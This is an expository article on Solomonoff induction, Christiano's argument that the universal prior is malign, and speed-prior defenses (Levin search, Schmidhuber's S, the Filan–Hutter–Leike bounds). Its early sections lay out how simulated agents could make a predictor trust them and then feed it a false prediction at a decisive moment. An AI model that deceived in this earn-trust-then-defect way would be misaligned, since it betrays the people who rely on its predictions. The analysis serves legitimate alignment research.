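# Speed priors, circuit-size priors and other defenses against malign hypotheses in universal induction

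## Universal induction and the hypotheses a defense must remove

Universal induction, or Solomonoff induction, is a general mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. Given a record of what has happened so far, it assigns a probability to each thing that could happen next. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the record, gives more weight to shorter programs, and predicts with the weighted average of those that fit. No algorithm can compute the weights, so nobody can carry out the method exactly. Theorists use it as a standard of ideal prediction and as a simple model of what a very powerful learner might do.

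In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, argued that this ideal has a flaw. Some short programs run whole worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who could have reasons to give a distant predictor correct answers for a long time and then a false one. A hypothesis is malign if it predicts well for a time and then errs in a way that serves the goals of agents inside it. Researchers have since proposed several defenses. Judging any of them takes some arithmetic, because the whole dispute is about how many bits different descriptions require.

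### The universal prior

Write the record of observations as a string of bits, x. Take a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, which reads its program from one tape and prints its output on another without ever erasing. The universal prior of x is then

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, offers a rough picture: M(x) is the chance that the machine prints x when random bits fill its program tape. A particular program of 20 bits turns up with probability 2^(−20), about one in a million. To avoid counting anything twice, the sum leaves out a program if some shorter initial part of it already produces x.

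The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x is the record so far and x1 is that record with a 1 added. After ten zeros, most of the probability goes to another zero, because the program "print 0 forever" is very short, while a program that prints ten zeros and then ones needs a counter and is longer. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list of results will reproduce them.

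M is not quite a probability measure, because some programs print x and then halt or loop forever without printing anything more. Their weight counts toward M(x) but toward neither continuation, so M(x) can exceed M(x0) + M(x1), whereas a probability measure would make them equal. A function with this kind of shortfall is called a semimeasure. Neth takes the defect seriously because beliefs that break the probability axioms expose their holder to sure losses in betting, and describes the usual repair, which rescales the two continuations at every step so that they sum to one. The malign argument holds whether or not M is rescaled.

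The prior can also be built from hypotheses instead of strings. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) averages over all hypotheses in a very broad computable class, giving each hypothesis ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)). *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) proves that the two constructions yield exactly the same class of priors, so "program" and "hypothesis" are interchangeable in what follows.

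Which hypotheses count as simple depends on the choice of machine. Neth points out that on a "gruesome" machine, with odd primitive operations, ten zeros followed by ones could be simpler than zeros forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that changing the machine shifts the bound on prediction error only by a constant, so the choice doesn't matter in the long run but may matter in the short run. But computable approximations, the only versions anyone could use, do not always converge with one another even in the long run, which is Neth's main complaint.

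If one hypothesis is k bits shorter than another, its prior weight is 2^k times greater. By Bayes' rule, the odds after some data are the prior odds times the ratio of the probabilities the two hypotheses assigned to the data. One bit of evidence is a factor of two in that ratio. Suppose the shorter hypothesis treats each new symbol as a fair coin toss, while the longer one predicts it correctly and with certainty. Each observation then doubles the odds in favor of the longer hypothesis, and after k observations the two are equally probable. If two hypotheses make the same predictions, data cannot change the odds between them.

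### What the prior guarantees

The property behind the theory's good reputation is dominance. For every hypothesis μ in the mixture, M gives each string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it, and the fraction is the prior weight of μ. The proof is short: M is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and the term for μ is one of them. Taking logarithms gives a limit on error:

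M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x), and therefore log₂ μ(x) − log₂ M(x) ≤ K(μ).

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. The left side of the second inequality is M's extra log loss, in bits, over the whole record, compared with a predictor that used the true process μ from the start. It never exceeds the length of the shortest description of μ, however long the record grows. For deterministic worlds, Hutter gives a version in which the probability that the mixture places on wrong symbols, summed over all time, is at most 0.69 times the description length in bits.

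The guarantee holds only under realizability, the assumption that the true process is among the learner's hypotheses. Since the universal class contains every computable process, this assumption seems mild for a computable world that forecasts don't affect. It is much stronger when forecasts do affect the world. M is uncomputable, so a world that reacts to its output may not be computable either, in which case the theorem does not apply.

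There is a second gap, which matters more here. The bound limits the total loss and is silent on when the loss falls.

### The malign-prior argument

Christiano's argument is easiest to follow in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020), which presents it in six steps with examples.

1. Only length counts against a program in the universal prior. Running time is free, which is the gap that a penalty on running time aims at. A very short program can therefore run an entire world for as long as it takes. Xu guesses that Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that live or die by a few fixed rules), a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading off the output might together need 16 bytes. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.
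2. In some of these worlds, evolution produces agents with goals, who spread and gain control over much of their surroundings.
3. The agents discover that their physics is simple, and infer that the program running their world carries real weight in the universal prior. Somebody in another world may be using that prior to make an important decision, so if the agents care about other worlds, they have a way of reaching them.
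4. A program that runs a world must also specify an output channel, meaning a rule for reading symbols off that world, such as the state of one cell every so many time steps. The agents look for channels that are simple to specify and within their control.
5. On those channels they write the data that a particular user of the prior has already seen, followed by correct predictions. The program that contains them fits the user's record and keeps its weight.
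6. When a decision arrives on which a false prediction would pay, they write the false prediction.

A program of this kind, which runs a world whose inhabitants choose the predictions it outputs, is a simulator hypothesis. It can predict correctly for a million symbols and then change course. Xu argues that this change adds nothing to the program's length, because the program's text contains a world and a channel, and the inhabitants form the plan as the world runs. Readers often object that such a program must be longer than one that never changes course, which would be true if the change were written into the text.

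The inhabitants' program still has to compete with the direct hypothesis, which consists of the actual laws of the user's world and a bridge rule, the part of a hypothesis that specifies where in the modelled world to read the observer's data. The bridge rule is needed because the laws produce a whole universe, while the data are the readings of one camera in it or the keystrokes of one person. Xu expects picking out the typing to be a very complicated procedure. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing My Mind About Christiano's Malign Prior Argument*, attributes this complexity to universal induction having no built-in expectation that its data come from a machine doing inference on an inhabited planet rather than from, say, the inside of a star.

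A simulator hypothesis also needs a channel rule, but the inhabitants can pick a channel with a short description. They also target only predictors worth influencing, so the program need not specify which observers matter. Xu supposes that they target only one in a million to one in a billion versions of the prior, and one in a thousand decisions, which amounts to an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits. In a review below Xu's post, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy identifies the bridge rule as the core of the problem, because malign hypotheses come out ahead by specifying it in fewer bits.

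In the comments on *Response to What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?*, a critic argued that nothing inside a world reveals which part of it the program reads out, so the inhabitants can only guess, and intelligence does not improve their guess. Christiano replied that an ordinary camera is also on the right channel only by chance, and that it is a single object built with no thought of output channels, while a civilization could cover many possible channels at once by running extreme physics experiments, building huge structures or scattering cameras everywhere. He added that the inhabitants need not be fully committed, since their program loses only about 7 bits if they make the attempt with a probability of 1%. His reply shows that unknown channels hurt ordinary cameras as well as the simulators. Neither side computed the size of the simulators' advantage, so it remains a matter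 of judgment.

### An example in bits

The figures below are invented, and they keep only two hypotheses in play.

| Part of the hypothesis | Direct | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the world | 400 bits | 350 bits |
| Bridge rule or output channel | 300 bits | 150 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 500 bits |

The simulator has prior weight 2^(−500) and the other hypothesis has 2^(−700), so the odds favor the simulator by 2^200, or roughly 10^60 to 1. Both hypotheses have predicted every observation correctly, so these odds have not changed. The mixture's next prediction is therefore effectively whatever the simulated inhabitants choose to write.

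Suppose the simulators now write something false. The mixture gave the true symbol a probability of about 2^(−200), which adds 200 bits of log loss to the roughly 500 it had already incurred in learning the record. The total of 700 bits is exactly what dominance allows for a world with a 700-bit description, so the error does not violate the theorem. The false prediction refutes the simulator hypothesis immediately and permanently, but by then the user has acted on the prediction.

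Small changes to the table reverse the outcome. If the simulator took 800 bits, the direct hypothesis would lead by 2^100 and the danger would be negligible. Wyeth reduces the question to a similar comparison, between the laws of the simulators' universe and a pointer to the predictor in ours. He also quotes a variant by Wei Dai in which both worlds have the same physics, so the simulators gain nothing from simpler laws. They make up for this by running a trillion copies of the user's world, which is worth about 40 bits. Wyeth himself counters that easily specified moments become rare over time, so a predictor that passes many of them unharmed should come to doubt that anyone will interfere. He concedes that this could take many years.

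Critics dispute the argument's third step. In *Am I Confused About the "Malign Universal Prior" Argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) objects that the prior is uncomputable, so no inhabitant of a computable world could simulate the people who use it. Defenders reply that a good approximation would be enough. Others accept the logic but doubt the quantities. Wyeth, for example, guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'"

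### Where a defense can act

One option is to lower the simulator's weight by penalizing a resource that a simulated civilization uses in large amounts, such as running time or memory. In the example, the simulator's penalty would have to exceed the direct hypothesis's by more than 200 bits.

Another defense leaves the weights alone and has the learner refuse to act on contested predictions. When the inhabitants write their false symbol, the direct hypothesis predicts a different one, and a learner that stopped to ask a human whenever hypotheses disagreed would avoid harm. The threshold for stopping is hard to set. Kosoy warns that a learner will always be pausing if it stops at every tiny conflict, but if it ignores hypotheses with very low weight, it will ignore the true one, which has a weight of 1 in 2^200 in the example.

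The remaining option is to change what counts as a hypothesis. The bridge transform, for instance, is meant to let a theory of the world do without a bridge rule, so that the 300 bits drop out of the comparison. Kosoy thinks a robust defense probably has to take this approach. She thinks the weakness extends beyond Solomonoff's prior to any reasoner that favors simple explanations, frames them as theories of its own observations, and is clever enough to think about who might be simulating it. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" Is a Special Case of a Simpler Argument*, likewise holds that the argument depends little on Solomonoff induction. If they are right, a prior with better weights could still leave much of the problem unsolved.

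## Levin complexity and Schmidhuber's speed prior, 1973–2002

The idea of penalizing running time is much older than the worry about malign hypotheses. It grew out of a method for solving problems by running every possible program at once, which the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned the method into a prior in 2000. He wanted a theory of the computation that produces our universe, not a way to keep simulated agents out of a predictor.

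### Universal search

Some problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Nobody knows a quick way to find the prime factors of a very large number on an ordinary computer, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. Levin (1973) studied such problems in a two-page paper, *Universal Sequential Search Problems*. Its second theorem, stated without proof, is that every such problem has an algorithm as fast as any other, up to a constant factor and an added term that grows at most polynomially with the length of the problem.

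The method, known as universal search or Levin search, runs all programs in parallel and gives each program p of length |p| bits a fraction 2^(−|p|) of the running time. It checks every output and stops at the first correct one. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, states that if p needs t steps to find and check the answer, the search needs at most 2^|p| · t steps.

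A 10-bit program receives 1/1,024 of the time, so Levin's search takes about a thousand times as long as that program would take alone. This slowdown doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so theorists can call it a constant, but for a 100-bit program it is about 10^30. Hutter found an algorithm that cuts the factor to 5, but it considers only programs that provably solve the problem, and it has added constants that he calls "tremendous."

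### Levin complexity

The logarithm of 2^|p| · t is |p| + log t. This sum measures how long a blind search would take to come upon an object, and its smallest value is the object's Levin complexity:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t(p, x) }, over all programs p that output x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to produce x. Levin gave the definition, using natural logarithms, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984). There he noted that an algorithm can list every string with a Levin complexity of n in a time exponential in n. It follows that Kt is computable, since one can produce the lists for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on until x turns up. Kolmogorov complexity allows no such procedure, because a short program that has printed nothing so far might still print x later.

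In Kt, doubling the running time adds as much to the total as one extra bit of program length. The penalty for time is therefore mild, and a trillion steps add only about 40 bits. Printing a million zeros takes at least a million steps, which adds about 20 bits to the length of a very short program. For a sequence of a million coin tosses, the program's length is much larger than the time term. Kt is much larger than K only for objects whose short programs all run for an immense time.

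### FAST, phase by phase

Schmidhuber began by removing the goal from universal search. With no problem to solve or answer to check, the same schedule computes everything that any program can compute. He called this algorithm FAST in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). In each phase i = 1, 2, 3, and so on, it runs every program p of length at most i for 2^(i−|p|) instructions and writes the outputs one after another on the tape.

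| Phase | 1-bit program | 2-bit program | 3-bit program | 4-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 instruction | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Each phase restarts every program with twice as many instructions as before and admits programs one bit longer. Restarting wastes little computation, because the previous phase took only about half as long. The programs are self-delimiting, meaning that no complete program is the beginning of another. By the Kraft inequality, the fractions 2^(−|p|) then add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most about 2^i instructions in total.

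A 100-bit program runs for one step in phase 100 and for 2^20 steps, or about a million, in phase 120. A program p that needs t steps to print x has enough time in phase i if 2^(i−|p|) ≥ t, or equivalently if i ≥ |p| + log t. So x first appears in phase Kt(x), rounded up to a whole number. All strings with Levin complexity at most k appear within about 2^(k+1) steps.

FAST thus prints each string as quickly, up to a constant factor, as the fastest program for that string running alone. Schmidhuber compares it with a cruder schedule called SIMPLE, which gives the first program on a list every second step, the next program every second step of those remaining, and so on. SIMPLE has the same order of speed but usually a worse constant, since a program with a short description may be far down the list.

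### The speed prior

In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objects that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which he finds at odds with the ordinary idea of simplicity. He postulates instead, as he had in the 2000 paper, that the total prior weight of all data that the most efficient method cannot compute within t steps should be inversely proportional to t. Data that need more than a million steps would together have a weight of around one millionth. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) loosened this to "at most inversely proportional."

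In a later lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber defends the postulate by pointing out that most data on a personal computer took microseconds to compute, a few files took hours, and very few took days. This supports a weight that falls as computing time grows, but it is weaker support for a weight that falls at exactly the rate 1/t. It is also limited to files that people made for their own purposes.

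Since each phase of FAST takes about twice as long as the one before, the postulate suggests giving phase i a weight of 2^(−i). This leads to the speed prior:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) · S_i(x), summed over all phases i = 1, 2, 3, …

S_i(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs whose output begins with x in phase i.

S_i is the universal prior with a limit on how long programs can run. As i grows, the limit rises and S_i(x) approaches M(x). The speed prior S is a weighted average of the S_i, with little weight on those with high limits. No program can contribute to S(x) before phase Kt(x), so S(x) is never much larger than 2^(−Kt(x)). Like M, S is a semimeasure.

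Schmidhuber also describes S by means of a coin-tossing algorithm called GUESS:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, set a budget of 2^i steps.
2. Run the machine one step at a time. Whenever it reads a new bit of its program, toss the coin to choose the bit and cut the budget in half.
3. Stop when the number of steps taken exceeds the budget.

S(x) is the probability that the output of GUESS begins with x. A starting budget of 8 steps has probability 1/8, and one of 1,024 steps has probability 1/1,024. Most runs are short, but the average running time is infinite, because doubling the budget halves its probability, so each of the infinitely many possible budgets adds about the same amount to the average. Schmidhuber had earlier used a close relative of GUESS to search for the weights of small neural networks, and he reports that the networks generalized extremely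 well on several toy problems. That version capped running time and used a different programming language, so the results are only weak evidence about S.

S has a practical advantage over M because an algorithm can compute S's predictions to any chosen accuracy. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) examines how many errors those predictions contain.

### Two programs that fit the same data

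Suppose two programs both reproduce a record exactly. Program A is 100 bits long and takes about a million (2^20) steps. Program B is 90 bits long and takes about a trillion (2^40) steps.

| | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior, 2^(−length) | 2^(−100) | 2^(−90) | B ahead by 2^10 |
| Kt penalty, 2^(−length) / steps | 2^(−120) | 2^(−130) | A ahead by 2^10 |
| Speed prior S | 2^(−219) | 2^(−219) | Tie |

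B is ten bits shorter than A, so the universal prior gives it 1,024 times as much weight. But B also takes 2^20 times as long to run, and a Kt-style penalty adds 20 bits to its complexity, so A gets 1,024 times as much weight as B.

The tie in the last row follows from the definition of S. A program with length L and running time t finishes in every phase from L + log t onward, and those phases have a combined weight of 2 · 2^(−L)/t. The program also has a weight of 2^(−L) within each phase, so its total weight is 2 · 2^(−2L)/t, which counts length twice and time once. The same holds for the coin-tossing version, because each program bit requires a lucky toss and also halves the time budget. A program can therefore run four times as long as one that is one bit longer and still have the same weight, whereas a Kt penalty would allow it to run only twice as long.

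This matters for using S against simulators. In the earlier example, the simulator hypothesis was 500 bits long and the direct hypothesis 700. Under a Kt penalty, the simulator gets less weight than the direct hypothesis only if it runs more than 2^200 (about 10^60) times as long. Under S, the threshold is 2^400 (about 10^120). The name "speed prior" is slightly misleading, because S puts so much weight on brevity.

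### What happens to slow programs in the limit

Schmidhuber's Theorem 6.1 compares the weight that S gives to slow and fast programs. Let x be an infinite string, and suppose that some program prints its first n symbols in at most f(n) steps. Let g be any function for which f(n)/g(n) goes to zero. The theorem states that the weight in S of programs that need at least g(n) steps to print those n symbols, divided by the weight of those that need at most f(n), goes to zero as n grows.

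The proof bounds each group separately. A program that needs g(n) steps cannot finish before phase log g(n), and all phases from there on have a combined weight of about 2/g(n). By the Kraft inequality, the programs within any phase have a total weight of at most 1. The slow group therefore weighs at most about 2/g(n), however many programs belong to it. The fast group contains p*, whose weight is at least c/f(n), where c depends on the length of p* and not on n. The ratio of the slow group's weight to the fast group's is at most a constant times f(n)/g(n), which goes to zero.

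Schmidhuber concludes from this that, for long records, the continuation is almost certainly one that a fast program can compute. He advises a forecaster who has seen x to choose the continuation y that minimizes Kt(xy).

The theorem does not specify when the slow programs lose. If A and B have the same lengths as before, but A needs n steps to print n symbols and B needs n², B stays ahead forever by a factor of 1,024 under the universal prior. Under a Kt penalty, its lead ends after about 1,000 symbols, and under S after about a million. With the 500-bit and 700-bit hypotheses, if the simulator takes n² steps and the other hypothesis takes n, the simulator's lead under S would last for 2^400 symbols, longer than any record could ever be.

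The theorem applies only when the ratio between two programs' running times keeps growing with n. If one program always takes a thousand times as long as another, its penalty stays at about 10 bits, regardless of the amount of data.

### A prior for the Great Programmer

The cosmology behind S first appeared in Schmidhuber's *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997). It imagines a "Great Programmer" who writes a program that runs all computable universes, including ours, on one big computer. This takes only a few lines of code that start every program in turn, while a single universe with its own particular noise usually needs a very long description. Some of these universes contain Great Programmers of their own, who also run all universes, and so on endlessly.

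The 1997 version did not penalize computing time. Schmidhuber wrote, "The Great Programmer does not worry about computation time." He used the universal prior to argue that a short program probably runs our universe.

By 2000 Schmidhuber had changed his mind about time. He argued that a programmer with large but limited resources would choose the fastest way of running all universes, which is the algorithm FAST. An observer inside one of them can infer that the computation has run long enough to produce an observer, but cannot tell which phase it has reached. He thinks it reasonable for the observer to consider very late phases very unlikely, since a programmer is less likely to run a computation that needs more resources. The postulate and the speed prior S both follow from this.

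Simulation is thus the premise of the speed prior. S ranks universes on the assumption that someone or something is computing them, but it has no term for whether their inhabitants run simulations of their own. Schmidhuber considered that case in 2000. An observer could build a machine that runs FAST again inside the observer's universe. If computing the first n moments of that universe takes on the order of n steps, the inner simulation runs as fast as the original up to a constant factor, which Theorem 6.1 leaves alone. Nesting by itself therefore need not bring an ever-growing penalty, but the constant could be large, so this does not show that simulators would beat the direct hypothesis.

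S also requires a stronger assumption about the world than universal induction does. Solomonoff assumed that a computable probability distribution generates the data, which allows for real randomness, while Schmidhuber assumed that a deterministic program generates them. He traces the idea to Konrad Zuse, who proposed in 1969 that the universe is a computation on a grid of simple processors.

### Predictions about physics

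If the universe is drawn from S, then some things that physicists regard as random are the output of a short and fast program. Schmidhuber's main example is beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino at an unpredictable moment. An endless sequence of truly random decay times would have no finite program, so S gives it no weight. He predicts that a pseudorandom generator, a simple procedure whose output looks random, sets the times, and that neutrons far apart may follow a common pattern. He expects similar hidden regularities in measurements on entangled particles. As he acknowledges, this contradicts mainstream physics, except possibly hidden-variable theories, in which unobserved facts fix the outcomes.

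The speed prior also predicts that the universe is unlikely to last many times longer than it already has. Each phase of FAST takes twice as long as the last and has half the weight, so a universe that has lasted until some phase has at most an even chance of reaching the next one. The chance that ours will last 2^n times longer than it has so far is therefore at most about 2^(−n), or about one in a thousand for a thousandfold extension. This assumes that each moment of the universe takes roughly the same effort to compute, and the bound would not hold if the early moments were much harder.

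Schmidhuber's 2002 paper adds that large-scale quantum computing will not work well. In the Serious Science lecture, he explains that the most desirable quantum computers, those able to break cryptographic codes, would require too much computation in interfering parallel universes. He makes an exception for some machines that simulate quantum systems.

No one appears to have published an experiment designed to test the claim about beta decay. Schmidhuber suggested in 2000 that evidence might be missing because nobody had looked systematically. When he announced the 2002 paper on an internet mailing list, Bruno Marchal's reply discussed other mathematical theories of learning but not the physics. In *Is Quantum Randomness Algorithmic Random?*, Calude and Dinneen ask a related question, whether quantum randomness is provably better than software-generated pseudorandomness, and describe their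 work on it as a preliminary attack.

A decisive negative result would be hard to get. The second billion binary digits of π look random, yet a short program computes them, so decay times that passed every statistical test could still come from a pseudorandom generator. Schmidhuber concedes that nobody can predict how long a search for the generator would take, and that the program running our universe might prevent its inhabitants from discovering it. He also says that his prediction about the universe's duration cannot be verified.

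Schmidhuber's claim about quantum computing is easier to refute, since a large quantum computer that worked as theory predicts would count directly against it. Aaronson's *So You Think Quantum Computing Is Bunk?* answers a different skeptic, but its argument is relevant here. He argues that if the usual quantum interference effects occur, then quantum computing is possible, because it is conceptually the double-slit experiment with many interacting particles. If he is right, Schmidhuber's claim requires interference to fail at large scale, which would be a major change to physics. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a finite version of the speed prior in algorithms written for quantum computers.

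The same issue affects S as a method of prediction. S counts steps on an ordinary computer, and known methods for simulating large quantum systems on such a computer can take exponentially many steps. If quantum mechanics is the correct theory, S may penalize it heavily for being slow and favor a wrong theory that is faster to compute. The forum post *Efficient Induction* describes a similar problem with a prior over efficiently computable hypotheses. It says that an assumption about ordinary circuits is almost certainly false, because real probabilities are quantum, and that using quantum circuits instead would fix the problem. In the discussion under *It's the program length that matters not it's time or memory performance*, a commenter observes that a prior of this type would heavily favor low-fidelity simulations. Such a simulation runs faster than an exact one because it leaves out most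 of the detail, and if it matches the observations so far, S favors it for taking fewer steps.

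## What a runtime penalty costs in prediction: the 2016 theorems

The predictions of Schmidhuber's speed prior S are computable, but for years nobody knew how accurate they were, except on data drawn from a prior much like S. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Daniel Filan, Marcus Hutter and Jan Leike proved the first general bounds on prediction error, both for S and for a variant that is easier to analyze. With some added arithmetic, their theorems show how much penalizing running time can add to the error. The increase is small if the process that generates the data is quick to compute, but it can be enormous if the process is slow.

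### A prior that counts length once

The variant divides each program's weight in the universal prior by its running time:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Like M and S, it is a semimeasure. Filan and colleagues also prove that, up to a constant factor, S is the same sum with 2^(−2|p|) in place of 2^(−|p|), which is the double count of length that produced the tie in the earlier table.

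Both priors give phase i of FAST a weight of about 2^(−i), but they also weight programs differently within a phase. S gives a program of length |p| the weight 2^(−|p|), while S_Kt counts every program that prints x equally. Under S_Kt, a short program has an advantage only because it finishes in an earlier phase. This difference makes S_Kt much harder to compute.

S_Kt has the two properties Schmidhuber wanted from a speed prior. First, strings that no program can print within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t. Any program that prints such a string takes more than t steps, so its weight is below 2^(−|p|)/t, and by the Kraft inequality the terms 2^(−|p|) add up to at most 1. Second, as the record grows, programs whose running times grow faster than those of the fastest programs have a share of the total weight that falls toward zero.

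### The limit on errors

Let μ be the true process, a probability distribution over endless sequences of bits. At each step a predictor guesses the next bit and receives a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Suppose one predictor bases its guesses on μ itself and has an expected total loss of L_μ over n steps, while another bases its guesses on S_Kt and has an expected total loss of L. Theorem 9 states that

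L − L_μ ≤ 2D_n + 2√(L_μ · D_n), where D_n = O(log n).

D_n is the average of ln(μ(x)/S_Kt(x)) over records x of length n drawn from μ. This is the average extra log loss of S_Kt relative to μ. A bound of O(log n) means that D_n grows at most in proportion to log n.

Suppose, for illustration, that D_n is 100 after a million symbols. If μ is deterministic, a predictor that uses μ makes no errors, so L_μ is zero and the S_Kt predictor makes at most 200 errors. If μ is so noisy that even the best predictor makes 100,000 errors, the S_Kt predictor makes at most about 6,500 more. The constant inside O(log n) depends on μ and is larger when μ takes longer to compute.

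The theorem requires μ to be estimable in polynomial time. This means that some program can calculate the probability of any string x under μ, to within a constant factor, in a number of steps at most polynomial in the length of x.

The proof turns the probabilities in μ into short, fast programs. It divides the line from 0 to 1 so that each string x has an interval of width μ(x). If each symbol is 0 with probability 0.9, then "0" gets the interval from 0 to 0.9 and "00" gets the interval from 0 to 0.81. A decoding machine reads program bits, which narrow down a position on the line, and prints a symbol as soon as the position must lie in that symbol's interval. The interval for twenty zeros is about 0.12 wide, so four program bits are enough to produce them.

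On this machine, the shortest program for x is at most 2 bits longer than −log₂ μ(x). The machine has to calculate about 2n probabilities to print n symbols, and each calculation takes polynomial time. The universal machine can imitate the decoder after reading a fixed description of it, so

S_Kt(x) ≥ c · μ(x) / (a polynomial in n),

where c depends on μ but not on n. (The time spent reading program bits makes the exact expression slightly more complicated, but this does not change the result.) The logarithm of a polynomial grows like log n, which gives the limit on D_n. Hutter had already shown how to turn a limit on D_n into a limit on loss for any prior.

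### Random data under Schmidhuber's prior

The same argument gives a much weaker bound for S. Because S counts program length twice, the argument shows only that S(x) is at least about μ(x)² divided by a polynomial. For a thousand tosses of a fair coin, μ(x) is 2^(−1000), and the corresponding term in S is at most 2^(−2000).

The limit on D_n for S is therefore O(log n) plus the entropy of the data, which is the average number of bits needed to encode it. A fair coin has one bit of entropy per toss, so the theorem allows extra loss in proportion to n. This bound gives no information, because the total loss of a predictor that loses at most 1 per step can't grow faster than that anyway. For a deterministic sequence the entropy is zero, and if a program prints the sequence in polynomial time, Theorem 12 shows that S makes at most logarithmically many errors.

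Filan and colleagues suspected that S has no guarantee like Theorem 9 for random data, but they left the question open. No later paper appears to have settled it.

A rough calculation suggests that S could make overconfident predictions. Suppose S gives each record about the square of its true probability. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, S would weight heads and tails in the ratio 0.49 to 0.09, giving heads a probability of about 84%. Someone who used S only to guess the likelier side would do as well as someone who knew the coin's bias. But anyone who relied on its probabilities would incur about 0.1 bits of extra log loss per toss, however many tosses there were. This is not a proof, because the calculation ignores polynomial factors that could change individual predictions.

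### The cost of computing the predictions

For both priors, Filan and colleagues use an algorithm that runs FAST for k phases, adds up the weight of the programs that have printed x, and stops when the remaining phases can add only a small fraction to the total.

For S, the phases after k add at most 2^(−k). Any n-bit record has a weight of at least about 2^(−2n), because some program lists its bits, so the algorithm needs about 2n phases and its running time is exponential in n. For S_Kt, the phases after k can add as much as 2/(k+1), because long programs that finish quickly count fully within each phase. The algorithm may then need about 2^n phases, each taking twice as long as the one before, so its running time is doubly exponential. Ignoring smaller factors, a 20-bit record takes 40 phases and about 10^12 steps under S, compared with about a million phases and 2^1,000,000 steps under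 S_Kt.

Faster algorithms might exist, but Filan and colleagues prove that none can approximate either prior in polynomial time. The proof for S_Kt is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm approximates S_Kt.
2. Build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, run the algorithm and choose the bit that it makes less likely.
3. The algorithm is fast, so a program can print this sequence in polynomial time. By Theorem 9, a predictor that uses the approximation makes only logarithmically many errors on it.
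4. By construction, the predictor is wrong about every bit.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so no such algorithm exists. The proof for S is similar.

The limit applies to the worst case. If a polynomial-time program prints the record, an algorithm can approximate S along that record in polynomial time, because the fast program appears in an early phase and has enough weight to make the later phases negligible. Under the same condition, an algorithm can approximate S_Kt along the record in exponential time.

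Quantum computers might help somewhat. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* considers a truncated version of S that, for an n-bit record, includes only programs of length n and only the first n² phases. An ordinary computer can calculate it in about n⁴ · 2^n steps, and a quantum computer in about n⁴ · 2^(n/2). For a 100-bit record, the exponential factor falls from about 10^30 to 10^15. The paper conjectures that computing the truncated prior is as hard as a class of counting problems for which a large further speedup is unlikely. It also gives no guarantee that the truncated prior is close to S.

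The trick of choosing the less likely bit works against every computable predictor. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces it to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's formal logic of induction. Putnam showed that no computable method can eventually detect every computable pattern. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) gives a quantitative version. For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it makes at least N/3 errors in expectation over the first N symbols, while another computable predictor makes none.

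This argument does not apply to the universal prior, because no algorithm computes it. S and S_Kt are computable, so each must fail on some computable worlds that universal induction would learn to predict. The same is true of any other computable prior, whatever penalty it uses.

### When the true process is slow

How well S_Kt predicts a process can depend on how slowly the process runs. Dominance bounds the prediction loss, and the bound is looser when the true process has less prior weight. That weight is fixed in the universal prior, but in a speed prior a program's weight falls as the record grows, because printing more symbols takes more steps.

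The derivation takes two lines. Let p be a program that prints the true sequence, and let x_1:n be the first n symbols. The sum that defines S_Kt includes the term for p, so S_Kt(x_1:n) ≥ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x_1:n). Taking logarithms gives

total log loss ≤ |p| + log₂ t(p, x_1:n).

For S, the limit is about 2|p| + log₂ t(p, x_1:n). The universal prior's limit is |p| alone, so the time term comes from penalizing slow programs. The table below gives this term, calculated from the formula, for several running times.

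| Steps to print n symbols | Time term at n = 1,000,000 | Added by the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| n | 20 bits | 0.0000014 bits |
| 1,000 · n | 30 bits | 0.0000014 bits |
| n³ | 60 bits | 0.0000043 bits |
| 2^(√n) | 1,000 bits | 0.0005 bits |
| 2^(n/10) | 100,000 bits | 0.1 bits |
| 2^n | 1,000,000 bits | 1 bit |

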